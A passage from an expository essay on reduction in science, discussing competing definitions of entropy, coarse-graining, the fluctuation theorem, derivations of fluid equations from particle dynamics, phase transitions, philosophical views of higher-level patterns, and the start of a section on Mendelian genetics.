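with an integral in place of the sum when the microstates form a continuum. If there are W microstates and all are equally likely, each p is 1/W and the formula reduces to k ln W. So the two definitions agree when the probability is spread evenly over one macrostate.

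Gibbs's entropy and Clausius's entropy stop agreeing when the gas expands. Suppose the probability starts out spread evenly over all the microstates with the gas on the left, and each microstate then evolves by the laws of mechanics. According to Liouville's theorem, the probability moves through the space of microstates like an incompressible fluid. A patch of it can stretch and fold, but its volume and density stay the same. Gibbs's entropy depends only on how much volume the probability occupies at each density, so it doesn't change, while Clausius's entropy rises by 5.8 J/K.

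Gibbs compared this to a drop of ink in a glass of water. The ink stretches into ever finer threads with the same total volume, yet the water soon looks evenly blue. He proposed dividing the space of microstates into small cells and averaging the probability within each one. The entropy calculated from these averages, called the coarse-grained entropy, can grow.

Coarse-grained entropy can rise while exact entropy stays constant, as in a system with 16 microstates grouped into four cells of four. At first the system is equally likely to be in any microstate of the first cell, so both entropies are k ln 4. The dynamics never takes two microstates to the same one, and after one step the four possible microstates are in four different cells. They are still equally likely, so the exact entropy is still k ln 4. But each cell now has a probability of 1/4, and averaging within the cells spreads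 this evenly over all 16 microstates, so the coarse-grained entropy rises to k ln 16.

For a large system in equilibrium, Clausius's, Boltzmann's and Gibbs's entropies all change by the same amount, to within measurement error. Away from equilibrium, they describe different things and behave differently.

| Entropy | What it belongs to | During the free expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Clausius | a body in equilibrium | undefined until the gas settles, then higher by Nk ln 2 |
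| Boltzmann | a single gas, given a division into macrostates | rises, with a minute chance of falling |
| Gibbs, exact | a probability distribution | constant |
| Gibbs, coarse-grained | a probability distribution, given a division into cells | rises, if the cells suit the dynamics |

Boltzmann's entropy passes the determinacy test once somebody has specified the macrostates, because the positions and velocities of the molecules then determine which macrostate the gas is in. Gibbs's entropy does not pass in the same way, because it depends on the probabilities of all the microstates the gas could be in, and the one microstate it is actually in does not determine those probabilities.

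### From a strict law to a probable one

In 1872 Boltzmann believed he had derived the second law from the mechanics of colliding molecules. His derivation assumed that the velocities of two molecules are uncorrelated before they collide. In 1876 his colleague Josef Loschmidt raised the reversibility objection. *Fluctuations and Irreversibility* (Carberry, Reid and colleagues, 2004) explains that for every trajectory that satisfies Newton's equations, the reversed trajectory satisfies them too. If we could reverse the velocity of every molecule in the expanded gas, the molecules would retrace their paths into the left half of the box. So it does not follow from mechanics alone that entropy always rises.

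Boltzmann replied by counting microstates. When a gas fills the box, some of its possible microstates do lead back to the left half, but they are such a tiny fraction of the total that we should never expect to encounter one.

Ernst Zermelo made a different objection in 1896, using a theorem that Henri Poincaré had proved a few years earlier. An isolated mechanical system with a fixed energy and a limited volume will, from almost any starting state, eventually return as close as you like to that state. Its entropy therefore can't keep rising or stay at its maximum forever. Boltzmann accepted the theorem but answered that the wait would be extremely long. If 100 molecules took a new random arrangement every millisecond, they would all be in the left half of their container about once in 4 × 10¹⁹ years, roughly three billion times the age of the universe. With ten molecules, this would happen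 about once a second, and Boltzmann conceded that the second law must fail for bodies that small.

These replies leave a problem about the past. Most of the microstates compatible with a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water lead to a more melted cube ten minutes later. But the laws of mechanics work equally well in both directions of time, so most of those microstates also came from a more melted cube ten minutes earlier. Counting microstates alone therefore correctly predicts that the cube will keep melting, but absurdly implies that it had been growing until now.

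The usual remedy is to assume that the universe began in a state of very low entropy, which philosophers call the past hypothesis. Boltzmann considered this, and also the possibility that our part of the universe is a chance fluctuation from equilibrium. But small fluctuations are vastly more likely than large ones, so if our part of the universe were such a fluctuation, we should expect to find much less order around us than we do.

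It is still controversial whether the past hypothesis explains the direction of time or merely describes it. Robertson (2018), in *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, notes that physicists usually assume a special state at the start of the period they are studying. This assumption lets them predict what happens next, but the same reasoning gives absurd results for earlier times, so some philosophers place the special state at the beginning of the universe instead.

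Reduction therefore replaces the second law with a corrected law of the kind Schaffner described. If a large system starts with low entropy, its entropy is overwhelmingly likely to rise over times much shorter than the Poincaré recurrence time. The corrected law also explains why Clausius never saw an exception to the original.

Some of the argument about reversibility conflates two laws. One is that an isolated gas settles into a unique equilibrium, which Harvey Brown and Jos Uffink named the "minus first law" in 2001. The other is the second law proper, which governs changes from one equilibrium state to another. As Robertson puts it in BSPS's *Time, and Time Again*, a system can't move to a state of lower entropy without a compensating change in its surroundings. In *In Search of the Holy Grail*, Robertson (2020) points out that the search for a microscopic basis has mostly concerned the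 minus first law. Loschmidt's and Zermelo's objections are also mainly about an isolated gas.

Roberts (2023) answers "No" to the question in his title, *Does thermodynamics have a reversibility problem?* He argues that the asymmetry of thermodynamics arises in non-conservative systems, such as those with friction, whose mechanics is already asymmetric in time. This removes the contradiction between thermodynamics and mechanics. But friction results from the reversible motions of molecules, so explaining why it only ever slows things down still requires an answer to Loschmidt's reversibility objection.

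### Measuring a fall in entropy

Experiments have since examined Boltzmann's concession about small bodies. In *Experimental demonstration of violations of the second law of thermodynamics*, Wang, Sevick and colleagues (2002) followed a single latex bead, 6.3 micrometres across, in water and found periods in which entropy went down. A focused laser beam held the bead in place like a weak spring. According to Carberry's *Fluctuation Relations*, a later account from the same group, they left the bead at rest for two seconds, then moved it relative to the water at 1.25 micrometres per second for ten seconds, and recorded 540 such runs.

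Normally the water drags the bead behind the centre of the beam, so the laser does work on the bead, and this work becomes heat in the water. But random impacts of water molecules sometimes push the bead ahead of the centre, and heat from the water then does the work. The researchers calculated the entropy produced in each run by multiplying the force on the bead by its imposed velocity, summing the product over time, and dividing by the temperature.

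Entropy fell in some of the runs over about a tenth of a second. These runs became rarer as the period approached two seconds, and Physics World's *Small systems defy second law* reports none beyond that. *Experimental study of the fluctuation theorem in a nonequilibrium steady state* (Wang, Reid and colleagues, 2005) puts the limit for the same experiment at two to three seconds. A limit of about this length is expected, because the standard formula for the drag on a sphere implies that pulling the bead steadily takes about 20kT of energy per second. Thermal fluctuations can easily outweigh the work done in a tenth of a second, but seldom the work done in two seconds.

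The experiment was a test of the fluctuation theorem, which Denis Evans and others had developed in the 1990s. If A is an amount of entropy in units of k, then

probability of producing A / probability of consuming A = e^A.

Producing one unit of entropy is therefore 2.7 times as likely as consuming one, and producing ten units is 22,000 times as likely as consuming ten. Turning one microjoule of work into heat at room temperature produces about 2.4 × 10¹⁴ units, so exceptions to the second law are too rare to observe in anything we can see and handle.

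Carberry and colleagues point out that the 2002 data confirmed only a summed version of the theorem, which gives the ratio of all entropy-consuming runs to all entropy-producing ones. They tested the theorem directly by suddenly strengthening the laser's hold on a resting bead, 3,300 times. After 26 milliseconds, the logarithm of the probability ratio plotted against A had a slope of 0.98 ± 0.04, compared with the theorem's prediction of 1.

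In *Comment on "Experimental violations of the second law of thermodynamics"*, Nieuwenhuizen and Allahverdyan (2002) objected to calling the 2002 results "violations". They argued that the second law is about the average production of entropy, and that the fluctuation theorem guarantees a positive average. For example, if each run either produces or consumes exactly one unit of entropy, the theorem gives probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27, for an average of +0.46. On this reading, the experiment confirmed the second law.

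Both sides accepted the measurements, so the dispute is about which law should be called the second law. Nieuwenhuizen and Allahverdyan are right about the corrected form of the law. Clausius's version did not mention averages, because in his theory a body in a given state had only one entropy value.

### Does entropy depend on our choices?

Gibbs noticed a puzzle about mixing gases. Suppose a box has a mole of one gas in its left half and a mole of a different gas in its right half, at the same temperature and pressure. When the partition is removed, each gas expands to twice its volume, so the entropy rises by 2 × 5.76, or about 11.5 J/K. If the two halves contain the same gas, the entropy doesn't rise. But the increase for different gases is the full 11.5 J/K no matter how similar they are, so it doesn't shrink gradually to zero as the gases become more alike.

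Part of the puzzle is how to count microstates. If swapping two identical molecules produces a new microstate, then removing the partition raises the entropy even when both halves hold the same gas, and putting it back would have to lower the entropy again without a compensating increase elsewhere. Physicists avoid this by counting the swapped arrangements as one microstate. That settles the case of identical gases, but we still need to know what counts as identical.

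The physicist E. T. Jaynes argued that a sample has an entropy only relative to the set of variables the experimenter controls. He imagined two kinds of argon that nobody can tell apart until someone discovers a substance that dissolves only one of them. Before the discovery, chemists say that mixing the two kinds leaves the entropy unchanged, and none of their predictions fail. Afterwards, they say that the entropy rises by 11.5 J/K, and they can use the new substance to get up to about 3,500 joules of work out of the mixing at 300 K. Jaynes held that both groups are right about their own experiments. A chemist who had not heard of the discovery would see an apparent violation of the second law when someone used the substance this way.

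Jaynes, following Eugene Wigner, called entropy an anthropomorphic concept. Adolf Grünbaum made a similar charge against coarse-graining, pointing out that people choose the size of the cells, and that whether the coarse-grained entropy rises, and by how much, depends on that choice. Michael Redhead called coarse-graining one of the most deceitful devices he had met in theoretical physics.

Robertson thinks these complaints are aimed at a bad justification. Textbooks often say that we average over cells because our instruments can't distinguish the microstates inside them. If that were the reason, entropy would depend on us, and better microscopes should lead physicists to choose smaller cells. But physicists don't consult the resolution of any instrument when they derive equations for diffusion or for a gas approaching equilibrium. And some groupings of microstates that match what we can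 observe produce no usable equations.

Her own justification is that a good coarse-graining leaves variables with closed dynamics. She explains this with Robert Zwanzig's method of splitting the probability distribution into a part to keep and a part to discard. For any split, one can write an exact equation for how the kept part changes, but it has two inconvenient terms. One depends on the discarded part at the start, and the other on the kept part's entire earlier history.

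The first term vanishes if the discarded part is zero at the start. The second term becomes simple if the influence of the past fades much faster than the kept part changes. When both conditions hold, the rate of change of the kept part depends only on its present state. Most splits don't meet these conditions. For example, we could replace the positions of everyone in Cambridge with their centre of mass, but we would have to follow all the people to predict how it moves.

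te Vrugt (2021) also points out how well such methods predict the approach to equilibrium, whatever philosophers may think of coarse-graining. This is good evidence that the chosen variables are nearly closed in the cases where physicists use them.

Another objection is that the rise in entropy is an illusion produced by repeated averaging. Robertson replies that if the variables are closed, averaging at every step gives the same result as averaging once at the end. In the example with 16 microstates, a single averaging raised the entropy from k ln 4 to k ln 16. She admits, however, that the method assumes the direction of time rather than deriving it. The same procedure run backwards gives entropy that rises toward the past, and physicists reject that version because it plainly doesn't match the world.

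Averaging at every step gives the wrong answer for the spin echo, which Erwin Hahn discovered in 1950. A radio pulse sets the nuclear spins in a sample turning in step in a magnetic field, which produces a signal. Hydrogen nuclei in a field of one tesla turn about 42.6 million times a second. If the field is stronger by one part in a million on one side of the sample, the spins there are half a turn ahead after about 12 milliseconds. As the spins get out of step, the signal fades, and a coarse-grained entropy that leaves out the pattern in their directions rises. A second pulse then flips the spins so that the ones furthest ahead are now furthest behind, and the signal returns as they catch up.

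This is close to the reversal that Loschmidt imagined. If the 16-state system takes its step and then reverses it, the four possibilities return to the first cell. But if we average after the first step, the probability is spread over all 16 microstates, and no reversal can concentrate it again. John Blatt, and later Katinka Ridderbos and Redhead, concluded from the spin echo that coarse-graining is mistaken in general. Robertson replies that it fails here because the discarded details affect what happens next, and that we shouldn't expect it to work in such cases.

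Her answer seems right, but we can't predict the failure from the coarse-grained state alone. A sample whose signal has just faded can look the same as one whose spins point in random directions, but only the first will produce an echo. To tell them apart, we have to know how they were prepared.

Closure is a good reply to Grünbaum, because the dynamics excludes most choices of cells regardless of anyone's preferences. It is a weaker reply to Jaynes. A description that treats his two argons as one gas is closed as long as nobody brings in the new substance, and a description that distinguishes them is closed too. The two descriptions give different entropies of mixing. Entropy can therefore pass the closure test but fail the uniqueness test unless we specify the variables. Everyone who uses the same variables will still get the same value, so entropy isn't a matter of opinion. Robertson herself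 allows that our size and interests affect which descriptions we find useful, and that a creature able to steer single molecules might not think of the second law as a regularity.

### Starting from objects or from theories

Philosophers still disagree about whether Boltzmann's or Gibbs's framework is the right foundation for statistical mechanics. Bixin Guo traces much of the disagreement to two approaches to reduction. In the first, which starts from objects, a box of chlorine gas consists of chlorine molecules, and any relation between the theory of the gas and the theory of the molecules follows from that fact. The second starts from theories. If one can be derived from another, we can then ask what this implies about the things they describe.

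Boltzmann's framework fits the first approach. The gas just is the molecules, so it has a single microstate, which belongs to a single macrostate. Entropy is then a property of this particular gas. From this point of view, Gibbs's framework seems to describe something other than the gas itself. Sheldon Goldstein asks what the probability distribution of an actual system could refer to, and David Albert calls it "sheer madness" to attach the laws of thermodynamics to probabilities instead of individual systems.

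Guo argues that these criticisms have force only if we start from objects. If we start from theories, we accept a theory because it predicts and explains well, and Gibbs's methods do this for magnets and plasmas as well as gases. Whatever the theory describes, including probability distributions, can then count as part of the world, even if it isn't made of molecules in the way a gas is. Guo also argues that it is a double standard to call Gibbs's cells arbitrary, since Boltzmann's macrostates are a coarse-graining too. Someone who starts from objects can defend the macrostates by pointing to the difference in scale between gases and molecules. If we start from theories, we can defend the cells by their closed dynamics, as Robertson does.

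Guo doesn't say which approach is correct, and the two may be compatible if one describes the world and the other describes how we learn about it. But the choice affects which parts of thermodynamics survive, and Craig Callender has described it as a trade-off. In thermodynamics, a gas that reaches equilibrium stays there forever. Boltzmann's framework keeps equilibrium and entropy as properties of the individual gas, but the gas will occasionally leave equilibrium. Equilibrium remains permanent in Gibbs's framework, but only as a property of the distribution.

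Nobody will ever notice the difference between the average entropy production and that of a single run in a mole of gas, but it shows up within a tenth of a second for the bead in the laser beam. At that point the average over all the runs is positive, even though the bead in one of them is taking heat from the water and turning it into work.

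## Fluids and phases of matter

A gas at rest has a single temperature and entropy, but to describe wind or a river, physicists need quantities that vary from place to place. Fluid dynamics treats air and water as continuous substances with a density, a velocity and a temperature at every point. Its main equations, the Navier-Stokes equations, predict how these change.

Air is made of separate molecules. A cube of room air one micrometre on a side holds about 25 million of them, and the number typically varies by 0.02 per cent from moment to moment. In a cube ten nanometres on a side, which holds about 25 molecules, the number varies by 20 per cent. So the density "at a point" is definite only if we average over a region much larger than the spacing between molecules but much smaller than the flow we are interested in.

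### From molecules to a fluid

The fluid equations are derived in two stages, first from the motion of particles to the Boltzmann equation, then from the Boltzmann equation to the fluid equations. *Derivation of the Boltzmann equation from hard-sphere dynamics* (Bodineau, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) sets out the first stage for a gas of hard spheres, which move in straight lines and bounce off each other. The full description lists the position and velocity of every sphere. The first stage replaces this list with a function f(t, x, v), the density of spheres near position x with velocity near v at time t. This discards the identity of each sphere and the correlations between spheres, such as the fact that two spheres that have just collided are moving apart.

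The function f does not obey an exact equation of its own. The rate of collisions depends on how many pairs of spheres are about to meet, the behaviour of pairs depends on triples, and so on up to the whole gas. Boltzmann broke this chain by assuming, as in his derivation of the second law, that two spheres about to collide are independent, so that the density of pairs is just the product of two values of f. The result is

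∂f/∂t + v·∇f = gain − loss.

The left side describes how f would stay constant along the path of a freely moving sphere. The gain counts collisions that leave a sphere with velocity v, and the loss counts collisions that knock a sphere out of that velocity. Both can now be calculated from f, so f passes the closure test as long as the independence assumption holds. (The assumption is also where the direction of time comes in, since it applies to spheres before they collide and not after.)

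The second stage keeps only five numbers at each point: the density, the three components of the average velocity, and the temperature. It keeps these because collisions conserve the number of spheres, their momentum and their energy. Bodineau and colleagues note that these conserved quantities and their combinations are the only functions of a sphere's velocity whose total every collision preserves. The collisions therefore determine the choice of variables, which helps the description pass the uniqueness test. Multiplying Boltzmann's equation by each conserved quantity and summing over all velocities makes the collision terms cancel, leaving laws for the conservation of mass, momentum and energy.

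These laws aren't closed yet either, because the rates at which momentum and heat flow depend on the detailed spread of velocities. But when collisions are frequent, they quickly bring the velocities in each small region close to the bell-shaped distribution of a gas in equilibrium, which the five numbers determine completely. Using this equilibrium distribution gives Euler's equations, which describe a fluid without friction. In a real flow the velocities lag slightly behind equilibrium, and the first correction for this lag adds viscosity and heat conduction, which gives the Navier-Stokes equations.

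The same reasoning predicts how viscous a gas is. In 1860 James Clerk Maxwell calculated that the viscosity should not depend on the density. If we remove half the molecules, only half as many carry momentum between faster and slower layers of the gas, but each travels twice as far before it collides. Maxwell found this surprising, and his experiments later confirmed it.

### Where the fluid stops

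A molecule's mean free path is the average distance it travels between collisions, about 68 nanometres in ordinary air. The Knudsen number is the mean free path divided by the size of the system. For air in a channel 1 millimetre wide, the Knudsen number is about 7 × 10⁻⁵, so a molecule collides with other molecules thousands of times while crossing the channel. In a channel 100 nanometres wide, it is about 0.7, and a molecule hits the walls nearly as often as it hits another molecule.

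Collisions in the narrow channel are too rare to bring the velocities to the bell-shaped distribution. Two samples of air could have the same density, average velocity and temperature everywhere and still behave differently a moment later, so the fluid variables fail the closure test. Boltzmann's equation still works because it does not require frequent collisions. Using f therefore restores closure, much as assigning separate temperatures to the spins and the lattice did for Purcell and Pound's crystal.

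There is no sharp boundary between the two cases. Engineers generally trust the Navier-Stokes equations up to a Knudsen number of about 0.01. Between 0.01 and 0.1, the equations still work if one lets the gas slip along the walls instead of sticking to them. The size of the system matters as much as the gas. At an altitude of 100 kilometres, the mean free path is roughly 10 centimetres, so the air flows like a fluid around something the size of a stadium but not around a tennis ball.

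### Proving the derivation

Physicists used this derivation for more than a century before mathematicians could prove that it works. In 1900 David Hilbert included the passage from atoms to continuous matter in the sixth problem on his list of open problems. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that mathematicians had some success with the second stage but were stuck on the first. Oscar Lanford proved in 1975 that hard spheres obey Boltzmann's equation, but only for a small fraction of the average time between a sphere's collisions. In room air, that average is about 0.15 nanoseconds.

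Longer times are harder to handle because spheres can meet again. If two spheres have already collided, or have both collided with a third, they are no longer independent. Any particular recollision is unlikely because it requires very precise trajectories, and it becomes less likely as the spheres get smaller. But the number of possible collision histories grows enormously with time, so a proof has to show that the combined effect of all recollisions is still negligible.

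Deng, Hani and Ma (2024), in *Long time derivation of Boltzmann equation from hard sphere dynamics*, showed this for as long as Boltzmann's equation has a solution. They represent each collision history as a graph in which a recollision closes a loop. Then they divide time into short layers and cut each graph into small pieces that can be estimated one at a time. As Bodineau and colleagues explain, the number of graphs with m meetings and r loops is at most about

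C^m m^r,

where C is a constant. Deng and his co-authors proved that the contribution of each graph includes a factor of ε^(γr), where ε is the diameter of a sphere and γ is a fixed positive number. They also showed that they could ignore graphs in which m exceeds a certain power of log(1/ε). As ε shrinks, ε^γ falls much faster than any power of the logarithm grows, so the loops lose to their own improbability. The factor C^m is harmless because the time layers are short.

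Deng, Hani and Ma (2025), *Hilbert's sixth problem*, extends the proof to a periodic box, where a sphere that leaves through one side comes back through the opposite one. It combines this with known results on the second stage to derive Euler's equations for a compressible fluid and the Navier-Stokes equations for an incompressible one. The derivation assumes that the spheres are identical and perfectly elastic, that they start in random and almost independent states, and that the solutions are smooth.

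The proof also takes two limits in a fixed order. First, the number of spheres N goes to infinity while their diameter ε goes to zero, with Nε² held constant in three dimensions so that the mean free path stays the same. Then the collision rate goes to infinity, and the Knudsen number goes to zero. The first limit makes the gas extremely dilute. In a box of volume 1 with Nε² = 1, a million spheres of diameter 0.001 fill about 0.05 per cent of the space. Reducing the diameter by a factor of a thousand increases the number of spheres by a factor of a million, but reduces the fraction of the box they fill by a factor of a thousand.

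Gao (2025), in *Comment on "Hilbert's Sixth Problem"*, correctly objects that the gas of spheres in the proof never becomes dense, so the proof does not apply to liquids. Molecules take up less than 0.1 per cent of the volume of ordinary air, but in water they are packed closely together and hardly ever independent. Gao also objects that the independence assumption breaks down as the collision rate rises. This is less convincing, because the proof shrinks the spheres before it raises the collision rate, and for any given rate they can be small enough to keep the gas dilute. Gao also denies that the result is about real fluids, but air is a real fluid and obeys the Navier-Stokes equations.

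Mathematicians regard the proof as a major advance with a limited scope. The Clay Mathematics Institute's award citation, *Yu Deng*, credits the three authors with solving "part of the problem" and describes the general question of deriving macroscopic laws from microscopic models as essentially unsolved. Deng won a Fields Medal in July 2026, and the citation in the Simons Foundation's *2026 Fields Medals Awarded to Four of World's Top Mathematicians* (2026) refers specifically to rarefied gases.

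In *Long time derivation of the Boltzmann equation from dynamics of short-range potentials*, Deng, Jiang and Wu (2026) have since extended the first stage to molecules that repel each other over a short distance. They also describe an OpenAI preprint from October 2026 that covers some forces with an attractive part. Real molecules attract each other, and without that attraction no gas would condense into a liquid. But these results, like the earlier ones, are about dilute gases.

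### Phases and the infinite limit

When water boils at normal pressure, its density falls by a factor of about 1,600 at a single temperature. To calculate such changes, physicists start from the partition function,

Z = Σ exp(−E/kT),

where the sum is over all the microstates of the system and E is the energy of each one. The free energy is −kT ln Z, and its rates of change give the density, the heat capacity and so on. The standard definition of a phase transition is a point where the free energy has a singularity, such as a sudden jump in one of its rates of change. For a system with finitely many microstates, however, Z is a finite sum of smooth, positive terms. Its logarithm is smooth as well, so there is no singularity anywhere. If we took the definition literally, no kettle would ever have boiled.

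The two-dimensional Ising model, a simplified magnet, shows where the singularity comes from. Each point of a square grid has a spin that is either up or down. Two neighbouring spins have an energy of −J if they agree and +J if they disagree. Four spins at the corners of a square have 16 possible arrangements. In two of these, all four neighbouring pairs agree. In twelve, two pairs agree, and in the other two, none do. So

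Z = 2e^(4J/kT) + 12 + 2e^(−4J/kT).

The logarithm of Z can be singular only where Z is zero, and Z is never zero at an ordinary temperature because it is a sum of positive terms. But Z does reach zero at some complex temperatures. A larger grid has more of these zeros, and they lie closer to the ordinary temperatures. In an infinite grid, they reach the line of ordinary temperatures at a single point, which is the temperature of the phase transition.

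Lars Onsager solved the infinite model in 1944 and found the transition at kT ≈ 2.27J, where the heat capacity per spin becomes infinite. Below this temperature, most spins point the same way. If up counts as +1 and down as −1, the average spin in a grid magnetised upward is 0.91 at kT = 2J and 0.78 at 2.2J, then drops to zero at 2.27J.

In a finite grid the heat capacity only has a peak, and the peak grows slowly, by about 1.1k per spin each time the side of the grid gets ten times longer. A grid with 100 million spins on a side would be a few centimetres wide if the spins were spaced like atoms in a crystal, and its peak would still be only about 9k per spin. Its heat capacity would differ noticeably from the infinite grid's only within a few parts in 100 million of the transition temperature, a range too narrow for ordinary measurements to resolve.

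In *Taking Thermodynamics Too Seriously* (2001), Craig Callender presented the puzzle as four claims that can't all be true: real systems have finitely many particles, real systems undergo phase transitions, phase transitions are singularities, and statistical mechanics describes phase transitions using the partition function. Callender would give up the third claim, which he thinks comes from applying the definitions of thermodynamics too literally to systems made of particles.

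Robert Batterman has argued that the singularity is indispensable. In his view, a smooth curve, however steep, does not approximate a singular one in any sense that helps explain the transition. His best evidence is universality. As a fluid approaches its critical point, where liquid and vapour become indistinguishable, the difference between their densities shrinks roughly as the 0.33 power of the difference between the fluid's temperature and the critical temperature. The magnetisation of certain magnets shrinks with the same power, although magnets and fluids have little else in common.

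Physicists explain the agreement using the renormalisation group, a kind of coarse-graining. They group neighbouring spins or molecules into blocks, treat each block as a single unit, and repeat. The descriptions of the magnet and the fluid become more and more alike, and both approach a description that further grouping leaves unchanged. A finite system can't have such a description at its transition, because repeated grouping eventually leaves only one block.

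Jeremy Butterfield replied in *Less is Different* (2011) that the interesting behaviour already appears in large finite systems, before the limit. The limit is mathematically convenient, and it is justified because it closely matches what these systems do. Universality seems to fit this reply. If each step merges a three-by-three block into one unit, a grid with 129 million spins on a side takes 17 steps to reduce to a single unit, which is enough for the descriptions of different materials to become very similar.

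Butterfield and Callender seem right about what exists, and Batterman about how physicists explain it. Nobody has a practical way to account for universality without using the infinite limit, but actual magnets are finite, so the definition of a phase needs the kind of correction that Schaffner described. A phase transition in a real system is a change so steep that the singular description predicts it well, and like the fluid, it becomes less well defined as the system shrinks. In 1997 Martin Schmidt and colleagues found that clusters of 139 sodium atoms melted at about 267 K, compared with 371 K for a lump of sodium, and absorbed the heat of melting over a range of temperatures.

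### Is there really a fluid in the box?

In *Real Patterns in Physics and Beyond*, Wallace (2024) imagines a sealed box a few centimetres across that contains a fluid, such as water or chlorine gas. One theory describes the contents only as about 10²⁴ atoms, and another only as a continuous fluid. If we believe in whatever our best theory of the box describes, it's unclear whether we should believe in the fluid. Wallace discusses four answers.

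Wallace uses "disunity" for the view that fluid dynamics and atomic physics are each true in their own domain and neither is more fundamental. He traces this view to Fodor's argument for the autonomy of the special sciences. It is plausible when a reduction is only hoped for, but physicists have already derived much of fluid dynamics from the physics of atoms. Wallace finds it inexplicable that we could understand how the two theories are related mathematically if the things they describe had nothing to do with each other.

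According to composition, the fluid is the atoms taken together. This suits Nagel's model of reduction, because the bridge laws can then be identities. For example, the mass of the fluid in a region is the total mass of the atoms there. But the atoms are separate specks in empty space, while the fluid is continuous. Also, we can write any distribution of particles as a sum of waves of different lengths, and Wallace points out that the clearest derivations identify the fluid with some of the longest waves rather than with the collection of atoms. That makes the fluid more like a property of the atoms' arrangement. Composition works even less well elsewhere in physics. Wallace describes the claim that a proton is made of three quarks as at best a forgivable simplification.

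Instrumentalists hold that the box contains only atoms, and that talking about a fluid is a useful pretence. Wallace replies that atoms are not fundamental either, so an instrumentalist would have to regard talking about atoms as a pretence too.

The last answer comes from a 1991 paper by Daniel Dennett, who was writing about beliefs. One of his examples was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules. A five-cell shape called the glider reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. No cell ever moves, but someone who knows about gliders can predict that an undisturbed one will be 250 cells further along the diagonal after 1,000 steps, without calculating what any cell does in between. Wallace's version, which he calls Dennett's criterion, is that a higher-level object is a pattern, and is real if theories that include it are useful,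 especially for explaining and predicting.

Fluids easily meet this criterion. Water is about one fifteenth as viscous as air relative to its density, so water flowing past a model ship's hull makes the same pattern as air flowing past it 15 times faster, provided the hull is fully submerged. This follows in a few lines from the Navier-Stokes equations, but we could follow every molecule in both flows and never notice what they had in common. Fluids also pass the unity test, since the same law covers a gas and a liquid whose molecules behave very differently.

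Wallace thinks the criterion is broadly right but worries about the word "real". If we can sort patterns into real ones and mere ones, then all of them exist in some sense, and it isn't clear what calling some of them real adds. If it only means that they are useful, the view is close to instrumentalism again. James Ladyman and Don Ross have proposed a more objective standard, based on how much a pattern lets us compress information. But Wallace asks how we could know that this is the right standard, and how two people who preferred different standards could settle their disagreement.

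Wallace's own answer is that physics represents the world directly through its mathematics. Describing the world in terms of objects and properties is a further step, and we are free to choose whichever description is most helpful. Suppose one physicist thinks that density is a basic property of each point in a fluid, and that we get mass by adding it up. Another thinks that the mass of each region is basic, and that we get density by dividing mass by volume for smaller and smaller regions. They disagree about which properties are fundamental, but they use the same equations, and no experiment could decide between them.

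On this view, the basic fact about the box is that certain quantities in the atomic theory approximately obey the Navier-Stokes equations, so their evolution can be calculated without further information about the atoms. Whether a set of variables passes this closure test is a mathematical question that does not depend on anyone's purposes. It is then true that there is a fluid in the box, because "fluid" is the natural word for describing those quantities at that scale. Wallace thinks this leaves nothing for metaphysics to explain.

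This removes most of the worry, but "approximately" leaves some room for judgement. At a Knudsen number of 0.05, we can calculate how wrong the fluid equations will be, but not whether an error that large means there is no fluid. Wallace is also cautious about applying his answer outside physics, because other sciences depend much more on ordinary language.

### Are the levels only in our models?

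Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Reductionism*, defends a view close to instrumentalism. He argues that only our models have several levels, just as scale is a property of a map and not of the territory. The world itself has only the lowest level, which consists of elementary particle fields and fundamental forces. For example, a computer model of the air flowing around a Boeing 747 may not represent any quarks, but the plane is still made of them.

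He denies that lift is an additional cause in the laws of physics, but not that planes have wings. A complete model of the particles would implicitly include every fact about the wings and the lift they produce, though someone would have to work those facts out. The best argument for his view is that anyone who treats the particles and the lift as separate causes holding the plane up is counting the same thing twice.

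The limits of fluid dynamics also support Yudkowsky. Molecules obey the same laws in a channel 100 nanometres wide as in one 1 millimetre wide, but the fluid equations work only in the wider channel. He recalls a self-described former navy gunner who claimed that relativity gives the wrong answer for artillery shells because Newton's mechanics governs objects at that speed. Yudkowsky replied that relativity would always be more accurate, even if it took too long to calculate.

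However, as one comment on the essay points out, something real must make it possible to draw the higher-level map. Density, velocity and temperature pass the closure test in a wide channel whether or not anyone models the air there. Yudkowsky could accept this, since it follows from the laws of the particles. He and Wallace would then agree about everything that happens in the box and disagree only about whether this kind of closure is enough to say that the fluid exists.

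Wallace's objection to instrumentalism is a more serious problem for Yudkowsky, although Wallace doesn't mention him. Known physics may not include a lowest level. Atoms depend on the quantum mechanics of smaller particles, and those particles are patterns in quantum fields. The Standard Model, the best theory of these fields, is an approximation that holds at low energies and large distances, and physicists can only speculate about what lies beneath it. Many expect even space and time to emerge from something deeper. If only the lowest level is real, then nothing in any well-tested theory, including people, is known to be real.

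Yudkowsky could answer that his view requires only that a lowest level exists, not that anyone has found it. This answer is consistent, and Wallace's objection doesn't prove that there is no lowest level. But if physicists discovered something beneath quarks, Yudkowsky would have to say that quarks, like wings, had only ever been part of the map.

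## The gene

Wallace's answer works best in physics, where we can identify the variables from the equations. Biologists had no such equations for the gene. They inferred it from how traits pass from parents to offspring, decades before anyone knew its chemistry. It is the clearest example of a discrete unit that split as they learned more.

Gregor Mendel published the basic patterns of inheritance in 1866, after years of crossing varieties of garden pea. When he crossed a round-seeded line with a wrinkled-seeded one, all the seeds were round. He grew plants from these seeds and let them fertilise themselves, and about a quarter of their seeds were wrinkled. Both results follow if each plant has two copies of a hereditary element and passes on one of them at random. If R is the round version and r the wrinkled one, the hybrids are all Rr, and their offspring are RR, Rr and rr in the ratio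 1:2:1. One R is enough to make a seed round, so three quarters of the seeds are round. Geneticists use "segregation" for the separation of the two copies and "dominance" for the masking of r by R.

The hidden elements allow predictions that the visible traits don't. Suppose a gardener throws away the wrinkled seeds in every generation and lets the round ones grow and self-fertilise. A quarter of the seeds produced by the original hybrids are wrinkled, but the fraction falls to a sixth for their round offspring and a tenth for the next round generation. "Round" fails the closure test because it has no fixed rate of producing "wrinkled". The rate is fixed once the hidden elements are known, since an RR plant produces no wrinkled seeds and an Rr plant produces them a quarter of the time in any generation.

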